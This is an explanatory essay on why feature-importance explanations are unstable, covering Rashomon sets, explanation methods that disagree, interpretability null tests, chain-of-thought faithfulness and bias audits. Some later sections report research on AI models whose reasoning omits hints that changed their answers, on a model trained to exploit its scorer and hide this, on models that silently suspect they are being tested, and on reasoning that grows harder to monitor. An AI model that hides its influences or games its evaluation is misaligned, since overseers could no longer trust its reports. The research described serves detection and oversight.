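With a margin of 2%, both models below therefore belong to the Rashomon set at $\rho = 0.9$. Reliance is the error after scrambling a feature divided by the error before, as in Fisher and colleagues.

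| Model | Weights (income, rent) | Expected error | Reliance on income | Reliance on rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income-heavy | 0.55, 0.45 | 1.000 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Rent-heavy | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.018 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The main feature is income in one model and rent in the other.

### How often the estimated order is wrong

The bank doesn't know the true weights and has to estimate them from $n$ past loans. With least squares and a large sample, the covariance matrix of the two estimates is approximately

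$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\rho\\ -\rho&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2) = \frac{\sigma^2(2+2\rho)}{n(1-\rho^2)} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}.$$

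The true weights differ by 0.1. With $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 loans, the bank will estimate rent's weight as the larger one this often:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.141 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 0.447 | 41% |

At a correlation of 0.9, two banks with separate samples of 1,000 loans would publish opposite rankings of income and rent about 36% of the time. Returning to a 1% error rate would take ten times as many loans. The sum of the two weights is much easier to estimate. Its variance is $2\sigma^2/(n(1+\rho))$, which gives a standard error of 0.032 at $\rho=0.9$. The bank can therefore be confident about how much income and rent matter together, but not about how much of that to attribute to each.

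In this example, retraining would almost never turn the income-heavy model into the rent-heavy one, because each weight has a standard error of only about 0.07. The Rashomon set contains every model that is accurate enough, including models a particular training procedure is very unlikely to produce. The bank could still end up with one of those models if it used a different procedure or decided to rely less on income.

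### A ranking cannot agree with models that disagree

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no method of ranking features can avoid this problem. They consider three requirements:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total, which the literature also calls completeness.)

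Suppose model A gives income a larger attribution than rent, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put either income or rent first, say income. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so it isn't faithful to model B. If it put rent first, it wouldn't be faithful to model A. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

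The proof needs only two models that rank a pair of features differently, and doesn't involve correlation or SHAP. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that this makes the impossibility close to a restatement of its premise. It is more useful to know how often retrained models disagree. If training is equally likely to produce either order, any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. But the two orders are equally likely only if the features are about equally important as well as correlated, so the claim in the paper's summary that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is too strong. In the paper's breast cancer data, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed places 48% of the time across 50 models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, did so only 2% of the time.

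The paper also derives how unevenly gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, divides credit between two correlated features. The predicted ratio is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, or about 5.3 when $\rho = 0.9$. In the paper's simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. A proof checked in Lean, a proof assistant, shows that the formula follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions idealise how the software builds trees.

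Two other parts of the paper need correcting. When the correlation is 0.9 and the features' true effects differ by 0.2, rankings flip 48% of the time in one table and 0% in another. The paper uses the 0% table to claim that instability disappears suddenly, and that switching to interventional SHAP therefore doesn't help. The other table shows a gradual decline, as does the regression formula, where doubling the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces wrong orders from 24% to 8%. Until someone explains the conflict, neither table is a good guide to how large a difference is safe. The paper also misreports a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which is about methods that have both completeness (in the adding-up sense) and linearity, as a proof that the two properties are incompatible.

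### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets, and compared how the models ranked pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with more.

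One pair of features is enough to make a dataset unstable, even a pair that no one would mention in an explanation. The survey therefore doesn't show that the top feature changes in 68% of datasets, although the paper's introduction says so.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. It gives the chance of detecting such a pair as 60% in one place and 32% in another. The binomial distribution gives 32% for a true rate of 10% and 60% for a true rate of 15%. But 68% could also be too high, because a pair with a true rate of 5% still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset has ten such pairs and they behave independently, the chance that at least one crosses it is 54%.

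Sampling error in SHAP accounts for little of the instability. Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, but only 11% were unstable when they explained one network 20 times with different background samples.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Their remedy, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models, computes SHAP values for each, and averages each feature's importance across the models. If the difference in importance between two features has standard deviation $s$ across models, its average over $M$ models has standard error $s/\sqrt{M}$. Two features count as tied if their average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced flips between correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%.

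The two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 are harder to separate. Their $\Delta/s$ is about 0.15, so with 25 models the difference would typically be only $0.15\times\sqrt{25}=0.75$ standard errors from zero. Reaching 1.96 standard errors would take about 170 models. The order of their averages flipped 30% of the time with 25 models. The paper reports no flips with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 probably used the same models.

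A tie therefore means that the order can't be determined from the models trained so far. The features may still differ in importance. For a lender, "income and rent were jointly the main factors" would be a more stable reason than either feature alone. Caraker and colleagues ran a simulation with five correlated kinds of income. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models the lender explained.

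### When only one model matters

A bank that uses one model might reply that it has no reason to care what other models would have done. Caraker and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking and that their theorem is about a set of models.

The reply is sufficient if the question is about a decision the bank has already made. A refused applicant who wants to know whether a wrong income figure lowered her score needs an explanation of the model the bank used. An average over 25 models could mislead her, since it might show income and rent as equally important when the bank's model relies mostly on rent. A developer looking for a fault in the deployed model also needs an explanation of that specific model.

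The reply is not enough if people will use the explanation after the model changes. Suppose the applicant spends a year raising her income by one standard deviation, and meanwhile the bank replaces the income-heavy model with the rent-heavy one. Her predicted repayment then rises by 0.25 instead of 0.55. The reply is also not enough for a researcher who wants to learn about borrowers, or for an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's training process tends to produce models that use a proxy for race.

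Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on the same breast cancer data with random sampling of the training data switched off. The rankings were identical whatever the seed, because every run repeated the same computation. When they trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable.

### Reporting a range instead of a ranking

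An analyst can report how much the good models differ instead of averaging over them. Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the models in the Rashomon set. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model relies substantially on the feature, and if the upper end is close to 1, none relies on it much.

They used this to study COMPAS, a re-arrest score with a proprietary formula. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they considered a flexible class of models that predict the COMPAS score itself, and allowed errors up to about 10% above that of a reference model.

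| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Every good imitation relied more on age, prior offences and the charge than any of them relied on race and sex, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly. This is stronger evidence about COMPAS than one imitation could provide, but it holds only if at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without access to COMPAS. The result also depends on the chosen margin, and Fisher and colleagues had no general way to compute the range of reliance for neural networks.

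Another version of the measure, meant for correlated features, scrambles a feature only among people who have the same values on the others. It measures what the feature adds beyond the others. In the income-heavy model, the measured reliance falls from 1.6 to 1.1 for income and from 1.4 to 1.1 for rent. A model with neither feature would have nearly twice the error, but a reader who saw only these lower values might conclude that neither matters much.

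The range is itself an estimate. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that both the size of the Rashomon set and the model class reliance change when one resamples the data. Its method is to draw many bootstrap samples, find the good models for each, and collect their importance values into one distribution. An analyst can then report the average and the range that holds the middle half of the values. Unlike the two ends of the full range, these show whether most good models rely on a feature or only a few extreme ones do. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the method works with almost any importance measure and gives much more stable results than a single model. But a feature such as collection notices could have high, stable importance without being a cause.

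### When methods disagree about the same model

Two explanation methods may give different answers even when applied to the same fixed model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered methods to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed. They didn't count differences in the numbers alone, since nearly all of them considered numbers from different methods incomparable. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another explanation of the same refusal.

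Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on slopes. They used enough samples for the results to settle, so random sampling explains little of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two slope-based methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

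Some of the agreement scores would be high even by chance. The COMPAS data have seven features, and one score is the share of the top five features that two methods have in common. Two random selections of five features from the seven would have 71% in common on average.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead different methods to "differently false explanations". That may be partly why methods disagree, but they can also disagree when both are exactly right. Take the model $f = 2a + b$ at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$. The slopes are 2 and 1, so $a$ ranks first. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, gives 0.2 and 1, so $b$ ranks first. Their experiments show a similar division. Plain slopes agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies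 slopes by the feature's distance from a baseline. On the COMPAS data, methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

An analyst therefore has to decide which question to ask before choosing a method, but few practitioners described doing this. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the times it was offered and Gradient × Input 7%. Their common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition is particularly risky because an explanation that reveals a fault in the model is likely to look wrong.

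According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their work. Seven had personal rules, such as using the method that was easiest to implement. Five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matches the model.

Caraker and colleagues later found that 97% of the feature pairs whose SHAP rankings were unstable across retrained models were also unstable under permutation importance, which scrambles each feature and measures the loss of accuracy. They take this as evidence that correlated features cause the instability, whatever the method. But an overlap of about 91% would be expected by chance, because 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods'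 flip rates is better evidence of a shared cause.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it. The developer can choose how much disagreement to allow. This could be useful to a company that has to give its customers consistent reasons. However, the training produces a different model, so the agreement is no evidence about which explanation of the original model was right. Agreement also becomes less useful as a check, since the developer has trained the model to produce it.

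## Tests on neural networks and language models where the answer is known

When two methods disagree about a large network, researchers usually can't check which is right, because nobody has an independent account of what the network computes. They can instead test methods on cases where they already know part of the answer. A network filled with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that reports learned behaviour in it is wrong. If adding a hint to a question changes a language model's answer, the hint mattered, so an explanation of the answer that omits the hint is incomplete.

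### Explaining a network with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights in 2018 and found that its saliency maps could still look plausible. Gradient × Input, for example, multiplies slopes by pixel values. Black pixels have a value of 0, so for a white digit on a black background the map is blank everywhere outside the digit, whatever the weights are. A viewer may think the network has found the shape of a 4 when the shape comes from the image.

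The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, about five in a hundred such tests give a positive result by chance.

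The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer. The researchers gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the lists over each sentence. Some patterns in these averages had a statistically significant correlation, at the 5% level, with whether the review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers, also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

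Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because it probably comes from real information in the words of the reviews. Even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with bad reviews.

A fairer test therefore compares the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. If $k$ out of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

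$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just under 0.05, provided that the trained network beats them all.

With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from 100 random versions of the network. At the 5% level, this means that at least five of the random networks did as well. Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment, and the later layers did show a growing advantage. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

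In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how a small language model, Pythia-160m, represented their names. The numbers the model assigns to words before its layers process them already explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers raised this figure slightly. When the researchers kept the initial numbers but randomised the layers, it fell to about 38% by the last layer. So the trained layers add some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

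A probe may recover information more accurately from a trained network than from random networks even if the trained network doesn't use that information. For example, a probe might recover a review's length from a network whose output doesn't depend on length.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that people often lump together as "fragility".

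| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample, random seed or setting would give a different result | Two SHAP runs put different features first |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly | LIME fits a line to a sharply curved model |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two parts of a network could account for its output |
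| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measurement answers a different question from the one in the conclusion | A probe can read sentiment from a network, and researchers conclude that the network computes sentiment |

The random-BERT example involves estimation error. It also involves a mismatch, because the probe measured what someone can read from the network rather than what the network had learned.

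The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. If $a(q)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the expected error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(a(q), S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr],$$

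where $\mu$ says how often each question comes up and $D$ measures the error. LIME fits this scheme. Its questions are what the model outputs for each altered copy, its permitted form is a line with at most $K$ features, and $D$ is the squared error. If the best line still has a large error, the form is wrong for the model. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, researchers should report all of them.

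Researchers should also report the uncertainty and compare the result with a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism in question. Random weights, shuffled labels or a partly trained network can each provide one. Most of these take little compute and don't require retraining the network under study. The scheme can't stop a researcher from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it makes the choice visible. The paper exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them.

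### When several pathways each suffice

Many researchers hope to avoid ambiguity by experimenting on a network's internal parts. They switch a part off, or force it to a chosen value, and watch the output. These are real interventions, yet they may not single out one explanation even for a fixed network. (The previous section's ambiguity arose between retrained models.)

The paper describes a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who switches B off by setting it to 0 sees that the output still equals $X$ and concludes that A produces the output. Another researcher switches A off and concludes that B produces it. Someone else might switch off each part in turn, find that the output doesn't change either time, and conclude that neither part matters, but the output is always 0 when both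 are off.

This is a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Forcing one part to 1 while the input is 0 resolves it here, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple.

| | Normal inputs | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | Equals the input | 1 | 1 |
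| Prediction of "A alone" | Equals the input | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of "B alone" | Equals the input | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of "A and B" | Equals the input | 1 | 1 |

Only "A and B" matches every column. In general, adding questions can rule out candidates that answered all the earlier ones exactly, but it can't add new candidates to that set.

We knew which interventions to try in this network. In a large network, other parts may compensate when a researcher removes a component (some call this the "hydra effect"), and which parts compensate may depend on the input. Nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would separate the pathways. An experiment can therefore establish that A is enough when B is off without establishing that the network works through A.

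People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm can accept all this, since they still need evidence that identifies it. But the paper's claim that non-identifiability is the common root of the field's failures is too strong, because the paper itself attributes its opening example to other causes, which standard statistical precautions address.

### Language models that receive a hint

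Language models can produce written explanations of their answers. Many now generate a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before the answer. Lipton's warning about text explanations also applies to these passages, because a model can learn to produce text that looks like good reasoning but doesn't describe what produced its answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

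Chen and colleagues ran a larger version in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed the hint it used.

Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

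The rates also varied with the kind of hint. They were lowest for consistency hints (35.5%) and for sycophancy hints (53.9%), which suggest an answer that the user favours. Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in what looked like grading code. Young describes another experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A model's overall percentage therefore depends heavily on which hints the researchers chose.

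The measured rate also depends on which classifier is used to judge the reasoning. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

A simple word search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. The final answers may instead omit it because they are short justifications that leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't see the hint acknowledged.

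Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied a setting closer to how people use these systems. Their hints revealed the user's preferences, for example a conservative outlook before a question about a county's vote on resettling refugees. Some stated the preference directly, while others were raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. The hint appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, such as an email search.

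They also required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention it, so their rates aren't comparable with the 25% and 39% above. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the hint came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

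Part of this gap may reflect coincidence rather than unfaithfulness. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers took the side that the hint favoured. Every scenario appears with each of two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the hint and took the same side both times would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues leave out cases where the model took a firm position without a hint, but coincidental matches could remain. If hints from tools influence answers less, more of the matches would be coincidences, and in those cases faithful reasoning would not mention a decision to follow the hint.

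The hint tests are better at detecting omissions than at showing that an explanation is honest, because a model could mention every planted hint and still give a false account of everything else. An omission also doesn't show that the written steps had no effect on the final answer. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also summarises, tested for that effect separately by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that it varied considerably between tasks.

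### Turning internal activity into text

Developers read models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but this may become less effective. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, but now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

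One such tool translates the activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation, the list of numbers inside the model at one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic explains that researchers use this indirect score because they don't know what an activation encodes, so they can't check directly whether a description is correct.

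The rebuilt numbers captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. This measures only reconstruction, so a description can score well while containing false statements. Researchers can check statements about the text the model was reading, because they have that text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details were common, although broad themes were more often right. Statements that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were also more likely to be true. But these findings concern statements about the input, and nobody knows whether they hold for statements about the model's plans or beliefs, which are what investigators care about.

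Interventions provide some evidence about those. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the end of that line suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit" and most often ended it on "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

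The edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was told to give an odd number but also that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change of the same kind did. The edit contained no number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

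### Finding faults with imperfect explanations

An explanation can contain mistakes and still help a developer find a fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This confirmed the fault without relying on the descriptions, which only had to be good enough to suggest the search.

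They also tested the tool on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers, and to conceal this. An automated investigator with the descriptions could discover the hidden motive without seeing any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. The descriptions didn't help the investigator find significantly more of the model's individual quirks. They also gave no advantage when it could search the relevant part of the training data, where a plain search did well.

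Simpler tools can be useful too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Tests of usefulness also need a null model, because an auditor might do equally well with descriptions of a random network.

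When these tools find no problem, that is only weak evidence that none exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspected it was in a test. The signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model's output never stated any suspicion. But on an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's output. The researchers had sampled only 50 points from responses thousands of words long, and even descriptions taken right beside a stated suspicion did not mention it. The researchers suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then checking these with other methods. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity.

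## Why an explanation may not identify a single cause of bias

Explanations can help developers find faults, and many people hope they will reveal bias. Suppose a bank approves far more applicants from group A than from group B. An auditor runs an attribution method on the bank's model, finds that postcode ranks highest, and reports that postcode causes the gap. Postcode may well contribute, but so may choices the bank made before the model had any inputs or after it produced a score.

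The bank chose an outcome for the model to predict and collected records, which may be less accurate for some groups. It then selected inputs, some of which may be proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected attribute such as race. It also chose a type of model and set the cut-off score for applicants. Bias can enter at any of these steps, but an attribution method only divides credit among the inputs. Every bracket in the Shapley formula compares two outputs of the same model on different inputs. The chosen outcome, the training records and the cut-off score are the same on both sides of each comparison, so none of them can receive a share of the credit.

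### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients who need extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one that affects millions of people. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs rather than illness, and less money goes to Black patients because access to care is unequal. Removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

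Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have revealed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the cost predictions were equally good for both groups. Even exact and perfectly stable attributions would have explained only why the algorithm predicted a certain cost for a patient. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of illness.

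They then worked with the manufacturer on a different target. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company first confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. A new version that combined predictions of cost and chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This reduction after changing the target is strong evidence about the cause. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The national data partly address that concern, though not for other companies' algorithms.

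*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows, for criminal risk scores, that predicting the wrong target can even reverse what a feature indicates. Judges want to know who will commit crimes, but the data record arrests. Suppose two people each had two arrests last year. In one person's area, half of all offences lead to an arrest, and in the other's only a quarter do. Assume that individual offending rates follow the same exponential distribution in both areas, with an average of two offences a year, that offences and arrests occur at random, and that nobody's rate changes. If $p$ is the share of offences that lead to an arrest, someone with two arrests last year is expected to commit $(1+2)/(0.5+p)$ offences next year.

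| Area | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed ($p = 0.5$) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lightly policed ($p = 0.25$) | 4 | 1 |

A good model of arrests gives the person in the heavily policed area a higher score, and an attribution would correctly show that the address raised it. But the address is evidence of less crime, because two arrests there typically represent fewer offences than two arrests elsewhere. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out a feature if, given the other features, it is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. They tested this on 25,918 real felony arrest cases but had to simulate the offences, because no full record of them exists. Deciding whether to use the address requires an assumption about crime that can't be derived from the data or an explanation.

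Attributions also do little to reveal faulty measurements. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) describes how pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, are less accurate for some racial groups than for others. An attribution estimates how much the recorded reading contributed to the model's output, whether or not the reading was correct.

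Explanations can be better at revealing a source of bias when the model is badly designed. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening. These have no bearing on strokes, but they identify people who use health care a lot, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. A list of the model's important features would include sinusitis, and a doctor would probably question why the model used it.

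### Two conditions that matter only together

Even if every cause of the gap is an input to the model, there may be no single answer to which input caused it. Suppose a model approves applicants only if their income and postcode are both favourable. Everyone in group A has both and everyone in group B has neither, so the model approves all of group A and none of group B.

Giving group B favourable incomes would close none of the gap, because their postcodes would still rule them out. Giving them favourable postcodes and leaving their incomes alone would also achieve nothing. But if group A lost either advantage, the model would refuse everyone and the whole gap would disappear. So income accounts for nothing if we start from group B and for everything if we start from group A. The Shapley value averages the two:

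$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = \tfrac12.$$

Income and postcode each get half the credit. This is a reasonable split, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing income alone for either group. Models that work quite differently can also have the same split.

| The model approves | Gap closed if only group B's incomes improve | Gap removed if only group A's incomes worsen | Shapley share of income |
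|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with both advantages | None | All | Half |
| Applicants with at least one | All | None | Half |
| Everyone with both, and half of those with one | Half | Half | Half |

The three models make identical decisions about the two groups as they are now, with identical attributions. Yet a scheme to raise incomes in group B would fail completely with the first model and succeed completely with the second.

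Anyone asking for "the" cause therefore has to say what would change and what would stay the same. The bank might be more interested in changing its own rule. If it dropped only the postcode condition from the first model, it would still refuse everyone in group B because of their incomes, and if it dropped only the income condition, it would still refuse them because of their postcodes. A historian might point out that past discrimination kept group B out of both well-paid jobs and favoured postcodes. That discrimination could be the most important cause, but it cannot appear in the attribution because it is not an input.

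### A model that never sees race

If a model ignores race, an attribution of zero for race is correct, but other inputs can still produce a racial gap.

In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty for relying on sex. The retrained model didn't use sex at all, and its attribution for sex was zero. But the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models predicted the same outcome for more than 98% of the test cases. The retrained model relied more on marital status and family relationships, which carry much of the same information as sex.

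This is a counterexample to a proposal in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020), which treats a negligible SHAP value for race as equivalent to demographic parity, the statistical independence of predictions from race. The reverse inference also fails. Suppose group A's higher incomes give its members 10 extra points on average, and the lender adds 10 points for everyone in group B to compensate. The average scores are now equal, but group membership has a non-zero attribution. Similarly, when Begley and colleagues corrected their model for fairness, the contributions of sex and family relationship almost perfectly cancelled those of marital status and other features.

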